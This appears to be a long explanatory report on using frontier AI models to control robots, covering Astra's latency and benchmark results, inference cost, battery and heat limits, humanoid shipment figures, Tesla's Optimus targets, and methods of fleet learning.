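Frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models, are too big for a robot's processor, and until recently they also needed another program to turn their decisions into movements. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the history from SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model divided a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag, and other software carried out the steps. A year later, Google trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first VLA. Its largest version had 55 billion weights, ran on four chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands per second.

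GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can output the exact position where a robot's gripper should go. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, and the fifth attempt was convincing. But Astra pauses for seconds before each movement. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that it is "not very useful" for now.

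By the roofline rule, one likely reason for the pauses is the time taken to read the model's weights for each token. A VLA produces a whole chunk in ten quick steps, while a language model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it gives a command. If a model has to read 100 gigabytes of weights per token, a B100 needs at least 12.5 milliseconds for each one, so 400 tokens take at least five seconds. A server can reduce this time by dividing the weights among several chips, at a higher cost. Moving the server closer to the robot would save only a fraction of a second.

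Many tests of Astra also leave out the effect of these pauses. In *LIVIN* (2026), a set of household tasks for a simulated humanoid, the simulation stops while the model computes its response, so a glass about to roll off a table stays in place. Scores from such a test measure whether a model can choose the right movements, but they are little evidence of whether it can choose them in time.

In most of these experiments, Astra is also only the top layer of the control system. In humanoid tests described in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a separate controller carries out its commands 50 times a second. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) reports that Astra set targets for the arms, torso and wheeled or walking base to throw away rubbish, open a door and go through it, and push a chair. These are individual demonstrations, so they show what Astra can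 do more clearly than how often it succeeds. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compares direct control with hybrids in which Astra checks the movements that a trained policy proposes. In some successful cases, Astra only prepared the situation, and the policy completed the task.

### The AA-Robotics-Sim test

The most systematic recent comparison of such pilots comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In October 2026 it released a first test, AA-Robotics, which uses physical robot arms. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a second in November, AA-Robotics-Sim, which uses a simulated Unitree G1. The G1 is a small humanoid, and this version has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

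The models control the robot by writing and running computer code, while a separate controller keeps it balanced. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and fitting a part onto a cart. For each task, a model gets five practice attempts in different scenes and may keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then makes ten scored attempts in new scenes, with changes to the room, lighting and task details. Full success scores 100, and partial progress earns part of that.

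GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of OpenAI's model, scored 71.0 and fully succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol, also from OpenAI, scored 53.7 with 41. Astra's lead of 18 successes is larger than chance would normally produce, but the difference between second and third could easily be chance. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 on the same test, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, so less than three months of development added about 25 points.

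The models failed mostly at work with the hands. All nine walked the robot past packages to its goal without moving any, and most of the models usually played the whole melody on the piano. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they put five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports that whenever a robot got the box onto the shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial, all the models had the information that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine broke it at least once.

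Knowledge and planning therefore seem to transfer to a robot more easily than touch does. Results on RoboDojo, the set of 42 simulated tasks on which Astra outscored the specialised policies, support this. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra does very well on tasks that require reading or arithmetic, such as arranging tiles to form the largest number, and badly on precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. Specialised policies showed the opposite pattern, so a few more precision tasks might have put another model first.

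Longer jobs are harder still. *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, describes LADDER, a test built by Nvidia and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. It reports that the best frontier models complete only about a third of tasks with eight to ten consecutive actions. A leading specialised policy could move one object but almost never managed five or more actions in a row. If each of nine actions succeeded independently, a one-third success rate overall would mean that each action succeeded about 89 per cent of the time, so an error rate that is tolerable for one movement can make most long jobs fail.

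Robots' Last Exam, a test released on 28 November, separates planning from the difficulty of using a body. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that nine models attempted 16 full jobs in simulated settings such as cafés, shops and laboratories. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. When the models had to use a simulated two-armed robot with ordinary limits on its movement, none completed any. Claude Fable 5.2 did complete 46 of 80 shorter tasks that started from a prepared position.

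### Speed and cost

A frontier model can work faster if it sends several commands at a time. Robocurve, a non-profit organisation, had Astra use two physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, Astra had to wait for a new answer after each command. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then gave Astra tools to change the speed of the arms and send several commands together. All ten attempts succeeded, and the median time fell to four minutes, according to Laurente-Ticong. The average AI processing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt, with no change to the model.

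These numbers come from ten attempts at one task, but VLAs benefit from the same mechanism, since one inference produces an action chunk with many movements. As with a long chunk, the model does not process new observations until the commands have run, so the approach suits tasks where objects, such as these bottles, stay where the robot puts them.

Even the improved system is expensive. At $12.72 for four minutes, Astra costs roughly $190 an hour to run, while an American manual worker earns about $20 an hour. In LADDER, some models cost over $6 per success on average, although many of the tasks consisted of moving a few objects.

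An owner can reduce the cost by calling the large model less often. At Astra's top price of $50 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token plan costs five cents. A new plan every ten seconds would cost $18 an hour, and one every minute would cost $3 an hour, not counting the cost of sending images. Using the large model this way is affordable only if a cheaper system controls the robot between plans.

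HomeBody, a system from Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology, works this way. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes how a Unitree G1 first explored a kitchen it had never seen, with Astra deciding where it should look. From camera images and laser measurements, the system built a simulated copy of the room, which served as its memory of things out of sight. Astra then chose among five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and specified where to use them. A gaming laptop with an RTX 4090 calculated the arm's movements. If a grasp failed, the robot tried another grip or stood somewhere else, and asked Astra for a new plan only if that also failed.

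In a laboratory kitchen, the robot collected coffee bags, threw away spoiled milk and fetched medicine from a drawer it had to find by itself. HomeBody needed no training data from that kitchen and no trained policy between Astra and the calculated movements. But the researchers have shown only two tasks, both in that kitchen. Astra runs in a data centre, and the robot stands still while it waits for an answer. Berliner Zeitung notes that parts of the published video run at 14 times normal speed.

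### Will large models replace small local policies?

OpenAI has reorganised its robotics work around its general models. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company moved its robotics researchers into its main research group and its hardware engineers into the division that develops products. At the start of the year, OpenAI expected robotics to build on models like Sora, its video generator. It changed its mind after frontier models such as Astra proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University took the move as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

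OpenAI says the change will speed up its robotics work, and it is still developing its own humanoid. It is also under pressure to cut costs after a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter. Shao notes that it has already dropped other projects, including Sora. The decision is good evidence of what OpenAI expects from its general models, but weaker evidence that they will succeed.

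Researchers disagree about how far this will go. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. The improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra supports his view, as does Robocurve's result, which shows that some of the slowness came from the software around the model. A single model would also keep information that is lost when a planner has to describe a scene to a separate policy in a few words.

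Zeyu Shen of Princeton expects robots to keep using small policies. He argues that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run inside a robot, which would still need a local model in case its internet connection failed. Faster chips will make Astra's slowness less of a problem. Its size is harder to overcome, because whatever makes a large model run on a robot's processor will usually make a small one run faster there too.

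Part of the disagreement is about which layer a large model would replace. In AA-Robotics-Sim, a separate controller handles balance, and nobody in this debate proposes moving that to a data centre. The dispute is over the layer above, where a VLA such as π0 turns images into reaching and grasping. HomeBody replaces this layer with a large model and conventional calculations, which works when the objects stay still. To catch a slipping plate, a robot must interpret new images several times a second, which today's frontier models cannot do.

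A large model could also write the fast part. The programs that models save from their practice attempts in AA-Robotics-Sim are an early form of this, since a program can respond to a sensor without waiting for the model that wrote it. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data for other robot models. If they do, better frontier models would also lead to better small policies. A fleet could then get most of its skill from one large model and call on it only occasionally while working.

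## Battery power, heat and the supply of robots

A robot that runs its AI on board uses the same battery for every inference as for moving its arms and legs. An owner can save some of that power by moving the computing to a server. The supply of robots is a separate limit.

### How long a battery lasts

If a battery holds $E$ watt-hours, and the robot uses $P_{\text{move}}$ watts for movement and $P_{\text{comp}}$ for computing, it runs for

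$$T = \frac{E}{P_{\text{move}} + P_{\text{comp}}}$$

hours. The table applies this to a humanoid with a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery that uses 400 watts on average for everything except its AI.

| Computer inside the robot | Power (watts) | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Small computer that only relays data to a server | 6 | 5.7 |
| Jetson Thor, limited to 70 watts | 70 | 4.9 |
| Jetson Thor at its rated maximum | 130 | 4.3 |
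| RTX 4090 at its rated maximum | 450 | 2.7 |
| Large data-centre processor | 1,000 | 1.6 |

Raising Thor's power limit from 70 to 130 watts shortens the robot's running time on a charge by about half an hour. A data-centre processor would use more than twice as much power as the robot uses to move.

The assumptions are close to manufacturers' claims. Tesla said in 2022 that its Optimus prototype had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery and used about 100 watts sitting and 500 watts walking briskly. Figure claims the same capacity and about five hours of running time for Figure 03, which implies an average of about 460 watts for movement and computing together. Smaller robots carry smaller batteries, and Unitree claims only about two hours for its G1. A robot that lifted heavy boxes continuously would probably run out of power sooner than these claims suggest.

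### The 45 per cent figure

Adamopoulos and colleagues, who built the factory server Robion, say that on-board inference can shorten a robot's operating time by up to 45 per cent. They cite *Offload or Overload* (2026), in which Pohland, Foukas and colleagues used a smart plug to measure the power that several robot processors drew while running four kinds of software: VLMaps, which builds a labelled map from camera images; the VLA π0.5; GraphEQA, which explores a building to answer questions about it; and a navigation program. VLMaps used the most power, followed by π0.5.

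Pohland and colleagues calculated running times for the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm. It has a 216-watt-hour battery, and its motors and sensors use 30 watts. With a 6-watt Raspberry Pi that sent all the data to a server, it would run for $216/36 = 6$ hours. They did not check the calculated times by running down the battery, and their tests of π0.5 used a pair of table-mounted arms, not the Stretch.

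Pohland and colleagues report a larger effect than a 45 per cent cut in battery life. They say Thor drains the battery up to 160 per cent faster, which would cut battery life by 62 per cent, to 2.3 hours. That corresponds to about 64 watts of computing, while a 45 per cent cut corresponds to about 35 watts, so the two estimates may describe different software.

Neither percentage applies to a large humanoid. The load on the Stretch more than doubles when 64 watts are added, but the same addition would shorten the 400-watt humanoid's running time by only about an eighth, from 5.7 to 5.0 hours. Cutting the humanoid's running time by 45 per cent would take about 340 watts of computing.

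Sending the work to a server may save little power if the robot keeps its large processor switched on. *Intra-DP* (2025) reports that robots used 95 per cent as much power when idle as when active, mainly because the processors and memory kept drawing current. The estimate for the Stretch assumes that the owner replaces the large processor.

A weaker processor can also waste energy by making the motors run longer for each success. In tests by Pohland and colleagues, Thor used only slightly more power than the older Jetson Orin. With π0.5 running on Thor, the two arms passed a tape from one to the other and put it in a box in 80 per cent of attempts, taking about 34 seconds. On the Orin they succeeded in 30 per cent and took 42 seconds. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, each success takes on average 43 seconds on Thor and 140 on the Orin. There were only 20 attempts per processor,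 but the gap is large.

### VLA-ULAP: calling the large model less often

VLA-ULAP, the system by Cao and colleagues that alternates between a large VLA on a server and a small predictor on the robot, also saves energy. The predictor has 7.4 million weights, about 1/400 as many as the VLA GR00T N1.7.

The VLA always produces the first action chunk. Each time the robot finishes a chunk, a fixed schedule determines which model produces the next. If the operator wants the predictor to produce three-quarters of the chunks, the predictor produces three after each one from the VLA. The predictor uses the latest images, the joint positions and the robot's most recent movements.

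Cao and colleagues tested the system with four policies in simulation. It made 45 to 77 per cent fewer calls to the large model and kept 95.0 to 98.5 per cent of the original success rate. With GR00T, for example, halving the calls reduced success from about 93 to 88.5 per cent. On a real arm, calls per success fell by 70 per cent for putting a ball in a bowl and by 72 per cent for putting a glue stick in a cup. Success did not fall in 75 trials of each task, although that is too few to rule out a small loss.

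One GR00T inference used 40.46 joules on a server graphics card, while one prediction used 0.122 joules on a small robot processor. From these measurements, Cao and colleagues estimate that VLA-ULAP used 70 to 72 per cent less computing energy per success on the real arm. The estimate excludes the processors' idle power, and the predictor ran on a Mac during the trials. Most of the saving is on the server. The robot's battery benefits mainly because the robot can carry a small processor instead of a large one.

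Robots can make a similar saving when planning. In *On-Device Robotic Planning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a robot check whether the scene had changed in a way that mattered before its language model reasoned about the task again. This was 15 times faster on average than reasoning at regular intervals, with a 3.73 per cent loss of accuracy. Skipping unnecessary inferences should also save energy.

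### Heat in a sealed body

Almost all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat. Most of the power a robot uses to walk on a level floor also turns into heat, mainly in its motors and gears. A fan can blow this heat out of an open machine, but a body sealed against dust and water has to conduct it through the frame to the outer surface, where the surrounding air can carry it away.

As a rough rule, a square metre of surface in still air loses 10 watts for every degree it is warmer than the room. For a surface of area $A$, a steady heat of $P$ watts therefore raises the temperature by

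$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{10A}.$$

Even without heat from the motors, Thor's 130 watts would make a torso with half a square metre of surface 26 degrees warmer than the room, which is uncomfortable to touch. A 1,000-watt processor would make it 200 degrees warmer than the room, so the robot would need fans or liquid cooling, which add weight and use power.

The robot's frame can absorb the heat from short bursts of computing. Ten kilograms of aluminium take about 9,000 joules to warm by one degree, so a 1,000-watt processor could run for three minutes before the frame warmed by 20 degrees. After that, the processor would have to slow down or stop. A hot battery also ages faster.

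Moving the model to a server takes this heat out of the robot, but the server uses energy instead. At 40.46 joules per inference and two inferences per second, GR00T needs about 81 watts per robot. A million robots would need 81 megawatts of server power, not counting cooling and idle processors, on top of 400 megawatts for movement. The robots also use energy to send images. Cao and colleagues cite a measurement of hundreds of millijoules per image over Wi-Fi, or a few watts at ten images per second.

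A shared server can be more efficient than many separate processors. Pohland and colleagues found that an A100 server chip processed four π0.5 requests together in 0.158 seconds, but took 0.253 seconds to process them one after another. More importantly, a building can supply electricity and cooling far more easily than a walking robot can.

### How many robots keep one post staffed

A robot cannot work while it charges, so an owner who wants a job done around the clock needs more than one body for it. If a robot works for $T_w$ hours and charges for $T_c$, the number of bodies per post is

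$$N = \frac{T_w + T_c}{T_w} = 1 + \frac{P_{\text{move}} + P_{\text{comp}}}{P_{\text{charge}}}.$$

The size of the battery cancels out. A larger battery means fewer changeovers, but it also takes longer to charge.

Figure's 2-kilowatt dock would fill a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery in about 70 minutes if no energy were lost and charging didn't slow down towards the end. If each robot consumes 470 watts in total, including 70 watts for its processor, an owner needs $1 + 470/2000 \approx 1.24$ robots per post. An owner with 100 posts would need 124 robots, or 170 if each carried a 1,000-watt processor instead. With a 500-watt charger, the same owner would need 194 robots even with the 70-watt processor. An owner with a single post needs two robots in every case.

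If people or robots could swap batteries in a few minutes, the owner would need close to one robot per post and would buy spare batteries instead of spare robots.

### How many humanoids companies ship

Research firms agree that shipments are growing quickly but disagree about the numbers. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) and *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno, report figures from IDC. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports figures from Counterpoint Research, and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports figures from Smart Analytics Global. The two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, are both Chinese.

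| Research firm | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | About 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives a fourth count, from a Chinese industry alliance, of more than 30,000 humanoids shipped by Chinese companies alone. The groups that made these counts may define "humanoid" or "shipped" differently.

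Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 robots for the first half of 2025, and IDC's growth rate of 432 per cent implies about 4,700. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for 2026, "up 2.1 times" from 2025. The 2025 total would be about 24,000 if that phrase means 2.1 times as many, or about 16,000 if it means growth of 210 per cent. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 for 2026 and half a million by 2030, while IDC expects 750,000 by 2030.

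Most humanoid robots come from China. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) says China shipped that share of the total, but Webtekno says customers in China bought that share and Chinese companies made over 95 per cent. Webtekno's account fits better with Gasgoo's report that AgiBot had over 45 per cent of the domestic market, since AgiBot's 8,600 robots are about 45 per cent of the 19,000 that make up the 77.9 per cent share.

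Many of these robots produce training data rather than goods. According to Webtekno, a major source of Chinese demand is "robot schools", which the government set up to train AI for physical work. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent of shipments, but Counterpoint expects industry and services to overtake entertainment, research and data collection only over the next five years. The two accounts may be compatible, because "commercial" could include entertainment, such as a robot hired to dance at a shop opening.

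### Price, wear and repair

IDC's figures put the average price of a humanoid robot at $29,600, down from $37,000 a year earlier. Webtekno calls this the unit cost, but it is total revenue divided by the number of robots. Zhou and colleagues mention a price of nearly $10,000 for one model, the Unitree G1. Part of the fall in the average could come from buyers choosing smaller models.

A robot's hourly cost depends on its working life as well as its price. A $29,600 robot costs $5.92 per hour of work if it lasts 5,000 hours and $1.48 if it lasts 20,000, before electricity and repairs. Long-term records are scarce because shipments have grown so fast that most humanoids are less than two years old.

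A robot with many joints breaks down far more often than any one of them. Suppose each of the 29 joints in a G1 fails once in 10,000 hours on average, independently of the others. Some joint then fails every

$$\frac{10{,}000}{29} \approx 345 \text{ hours},$$

or about every 18 days for a robot that works around the clock except when charging. An owner with 1,000 of them would have some 56 breakdowns a day. If each repair took two days, about a tenth of the fleet would be out of action at any time, and the 100 posts that needed 124 robots would need about 137.

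Repairs can't keep a robot going forever, so an owner also needs replacements. A fleet of a million robots that last two years needs 500,000 new ones a year to stay the same size, which is as many as Smart Analytics Global forecasts the whole world will make in 2030.

### Hands, actuators and magnets

Each joint needs an actuator, a unit that typically combines a motor, gears and sensors. A humanoid needs dozens, and the hands are especially difficult because they pack many small, strong and precise actuators into very little space. The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* reports that Musk said Optimus needs at least human-level dexterity to be useful outside controlled factory settings.

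Optimus has roughly 10,000 unique parts, and Musk told investors that no supply chain for it exists. According to The Next Web, Chinese makers can buy actuators and precision motors from suppliers to the smartphone industry, while Tesla is building its manufacturing base from scratch. Even if each part were in stock on 99.99 per cent of days, all 10,000 would be in stock at the same time on only 37 per cent of days.

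The strongest compact motors use magnets made with rare earth metals such as neodymium, and China makes most of the world's supply. In April 2025, Musk said Chinese export controls on these magnets had affected Optimus. At 3 kilograms per robot, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes of magnets, a small part of annual world output. A robot maker outside China is therefore more likely to lose access to magnets for political reasons than because of a global shortage.

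### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Tesla has repeatedly announced targets for Optimus that it then missed or stopped repeating. The table combines statements from The Next Web and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (2026) with the more recent weekly target.

| Target | Record |
|---|---|
| Low production by 2025, for use in Tesla's own factories | Over 1,000 robots in the factories by January 2026, collecting data but doing no useful work |
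| High production in 2026, for other companies | Tesla dropped the words "mass production" from its presentation for the second quarter of 2026 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 robots in 2026 (stated in January 2025) | Tesla is not among IDC's ten largest makers in the first half, although tenth place took only some dozens of robots |
| 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | Production has started |
| 100,000 a month within five years (stated in 2025) | Not yet due |

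Tesla may have made more robots than its absence from IDC's list suggests, because IDC may not count robots that Tesla builds for itself. Even so, 20,000 a week is about a million a year, roughly 17 to 20 times the number the research firms expect all makers together to ship in 2026.

Musk predicted that early production would be "agonizingly slow" and then "insanely fast". He argues that output grows more slowly the more new parts and production steps a product has, and almost everything in Optimus is new. Tesla's Model 3 car gives this some support. Musk wanted 5,000 a week by December 2017, and Tesla reached that rate about half a year late, in the summer of 2018, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. The Model 3 was a much easier case, though, because suppliers already knew how to make most kinds of car part and customers already knew what they would use a car for.

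### Why copying software does not supply bodies

Suppose all 25,000 humanoids in IDC's count worked around the clock, stopping only to charge. With 1.24 robots needed to keep each post staffed, each robot would work about 19.4 hours a day. Together they would provide about 485,000 hours of physical work a day, however many copies of their policy existed. That equals about 61,000 people on eight-hour shifts, if the robots worked as fast and as well as people do.

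Better software can make each hour of a robot's operation more productive. A policy that worked twice as fast without extra failures would increase output as much as doubling the fleet, and one that moved more smoothly could save energy and make the joints last longer.

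## How robots share what they learn

Fleet learning means improving one policy with data from many robots and sending the result back to all of them. Shimabukuro (2026) points out in *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids*, a blog article written with AI assistance, that each robot normally runs its own copy of the same weights and receives new versions from time to time. Published research systems also work this way, although the fastest send out new versions very often. Robot makers often talk as if the robots learned together in real time. For example, Brett Adcock, the head of Figure, said in 2025 that the company's robots "can share a neural network".

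### The fleet-learning cycle

Suppose a robot packing phones drops a charger. It records the camera images, joint positions and movements of the whole attempt, called an episode. Most of what a competent robot records is routine, so its developers select the recordings worth keeping, and the robot uploads them. A person or a program labels the episode a failure. A central computer then trains the policy on this and other episodes, the developers test the new version, and every robot downloads it.

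The order of the steps can vary, and some can be automatic. Pan, Feng and colleagues at AgiBot describe a fast version in *SOP* (2026). Their robots upload each episode as soon as it ends. The central computer publishes new weights after every 25 training steps, each a small adjustment based on a batch of examples. It sends only the weights that have changed, about 780 megabytes, and they arrive within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot switches to the new weights only between episodes, so no recording mixes two versions.

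Pan and colleagues ran their formal trials after training, which is reasonable in a laboratory with people on hand. But a company with robots in customers' homes would want to test each version before release, because a faulty update could reach every robot.

More frequent updates do not always help. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 16 robots learn to pack phones. The policy succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials when the robots received new weights every 500 steps, but in only 75.0 per cent when they received them every 100, possibly because they gathered too little experience with each version. With updates every 1,500 steps, the policy succeeded in 80.0 per cent of trials. With 120 trials, chance could explain the difference between this and the best result.

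### Experience, weights or notes

Robots can share raw experience, changes to their weights, or written notes and code.

Raw experience is the most informative, because the central computer can learn from details that nobody thought important at the time. It is also bulky. One phone-packing episode takes up 1.58 gigabytes, with about 3,500 time steps and 0.45 megabytes of uncompressed images in each. In their largest run, Yu and colleagues used 96 robots, which together completed about 24 episodes a minute. Uploading all of these episodes takes about 5 gigabits per second, and the researchers had a dedicated link that could carry 30 gigabits per second. Compressing the images would reduce the load considerably.

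A robot could instead train on its own recordings and send only the new weights. A policy with 2.7 billion two-byte weights takes up 5.4 gigabytes, as much as three or four phone-packing episodes, no matter how many episodes the robot has learned from. But every robot would then need enough computing power to train a VLA, which takes far more than running one, and the owner would have to combine all the robots' weights into one policy.

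Notes and code are the smallest things robots can share. A note such as "the freezer door sticks, so pull the lower corner first" could help any robot whose AI can read it, even one with a different body, and a person can check it before it spreads. RoboEarth's robots similarly shared maps and task descriptions, and the models in AA-Robotics-Sim kept notes and programs from their practice attempts. But a note leaves out whatever its writer did not notice, and some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how a plug feels when it is slightly out of line with the socket.

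### Averaging weights

The standard way to combine weights is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google developed for mobile phones. Each of $K$ devices starts from the same weights, trains on its own data and sends back its new weights $\theta_k$. If device $k$ trained on $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples, the new shared weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k.$$

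Take a policy with just two weights, which set the gripping force for jars and for eggs. Both start at 10 newtons. Robot A grips 300 jars and learns that they need 20 newtons. Robot B grips 100 eggs and learns that they need 4. Neither changes the weight for the object it never handled, so the averages are

$$\text{jars: } \tfrac{300}{400}\times 20 + \tfrac{100}{400}\times 10 = 17.5, \qquad \text{eggs: } \tfrac{300}{400}\times 10 + \tfrac{100}{400}\times 4 = 8.5.$$

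The fleet now grips eggs with more than twice the force they need, although training on both robots' recordings would have given 4 newtons for eggs and 20 for the other object. Averaging dilutes what each robot learned when the robots' data differ. Repeating the process shrinks the error for eggs by a quarter each round, so it takes nine rounds to fall from 6 newtons to below 0.5. In a real network the two skills would share many weights, and training on each robot's data might push the same weight in opposite directions. More rounds may then never produce a policy that handles both objects well.

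Averaging two robots' network weights can fail even when both robots have learned exactly the same thing. Suppose a small network moves a gripper sideways to even out the pressure on its two fingers. Its output should be $x - y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two pressures. In robot A's network, the first unit takes $x$ as input and has an output weight of 1, and the second takes $y$ and has an output weight of −1. Robot B's network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks compute $x - y$, but averaging their output weights gives $(1-1)/2 = 0$ for each unit, so the averaged network never moves the gripper.

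Robots that start from the same weights and train only briefly usually avoid this problem, because each unit in their neural networks keeps roughly the same role. The problem is more serious for policies trained separately from different starting weights.

### Policy merging

*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) proposes a way to combine such policies without sending the training data. The method, FLEET-MERGE, rearranges each network so that units with similar roles line up, then averages the weights. In the gripper example, swapping robot B's two units makes the networks identical, so averaging leaves the weights unchanged.

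Real networks are harder to line up because a layer of just 100 units can be arranged in about $10^{158}$ ways. A program has to match similar units instead of trying every order. FLEET-MERGE was designed for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next, so it also has to apply the new order to the connections that hold this memory. In simulation, it combined policies for 50 tasks into one that performed well on nearly all of them.

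Lining up the units does not resolve a real conflict in the data, such as the one between jars and eggs. The large fleet experiments of 2026 avoid both problems by sending recordings to one central computer, which trains a single set of weights.

### The arm farm, RT-X and AutoRT

Google ran an early large experiment of this kind, known as the arm farm. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues reported that up to 14 robot arms had made more than 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins over two months. The arms labelled each attempt by checking whether they had picked something up. A network learned to predict from the camera image whether a movement would succeed in grasping an object. The cameras were in slightly different positions and the fingers had worn by different amounts, so the network had to learn to cope with variation between robots. A later Google system, QT-Opt, learned from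 over 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

These arms all had the same design and practised one skill. In 2023, Google DeepMind and a group of university laboratories pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment and used it to train the RT-X policies. At laboratories with little data of their own, the smaller policy, RT-1-X, succeeded on average 50 per cent more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. Where a robot already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did no better than a policy trained on that robot's data alone, but the much larger RT-2-X did better. Data from other robots therefore helped most when a robot had little of its own, and the network had to be large enough to use it.

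AutoRT, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, collected more varied experience for robots to learn from. A language model suggested tasks based on what each robot's camera showed, and the robot then tried one by itself or with a person controlling it. Over seven months, 52 robots, with up to 20 working at once, made 77,000 attempts at 6,650 tasks in office buildings. This showed that a few people could supervise varied data collection, but it did not test whether a policy could continually improve from its own work.

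### Learning from robots at work

More recent systems train a policy on what happens when robots use it. Physical Intelligence (2025), the American company that developed π0 and π0.5, introduced a method called RECAP in *A VLA That Learns From Experience*. The robots work by themselves, and people sometimes correct them. A second network estimates how well each attempt is going. If the attempt is going better after a movement than the network predicted, the movement is labeled good. The policy trains on both good and bad movements with their labels, and developers then run it with the "good" label to get good movements. The company reports that on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the work completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included folding laundry in real homes and making espresso.

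In *SOP*, Pan and colleagues used the faster cycle to train one policy on ten robots for three hours, while people took over when a robot was about to fail. The policy then succeeded in 94 to 98 per cent of attempts at stocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes. In a separate test on a weaker policy, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent, while three hours of learning on the robots raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 per cent. Unlike human demonstrations, a policy's own attempts reveal the mistakes it makes.

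In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 robots to do eight tasks, including restocking a freezer and brewing tea. Their method learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. A policy that only imitated demonstrations had an average score of 0.76. Training on existing recordings, which included failures, raised the score to 0.88, and four hours of training with the fleet raised it to 0.95. More than half of the improvement came before the fleet collected any new data. On the four longest tasks, the new data helped about as much as the existing recordings. The average combines two measures, because scores on the long tasks included credit for individual steps, while scores on the others counted only complete success.

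The largest of these experiments, by Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, used 96 robots. It began with a version of π0 that people had trained with demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only labelled each episode a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger. The policy learned by imitating the fleet's own successes.

Failures determined which successes to practise most. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of its recording from just before the failure and searched the fleet's successes for the ten most similar segments. Each action chunk in the successful recordings has a priority $w$, and the chance of training on it is proportional to $w$. After each search,

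$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_{\text{old}} + m,$$

where $m$ is the share of the chunk that lies in a retrieved segment. A new chunk starts at 0.5. If the search retrieves all of it, its priority rises to 1.44, while that of a chunk it misses falls to 0.44. The policy then practises the first chunk more than three times as often. With 16 robots, turning off this search reduced success from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent.

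The 96 robots raised the success rate for packing phones from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. Six people controlling the same type of robot remotely averaged 75 per cent, although individual results ranged from 25 to 95. On four other tasks, smaller fleets reached between 93.3 and 99.2 per cent. All the trials used two robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement transferred to other machines of the same model.

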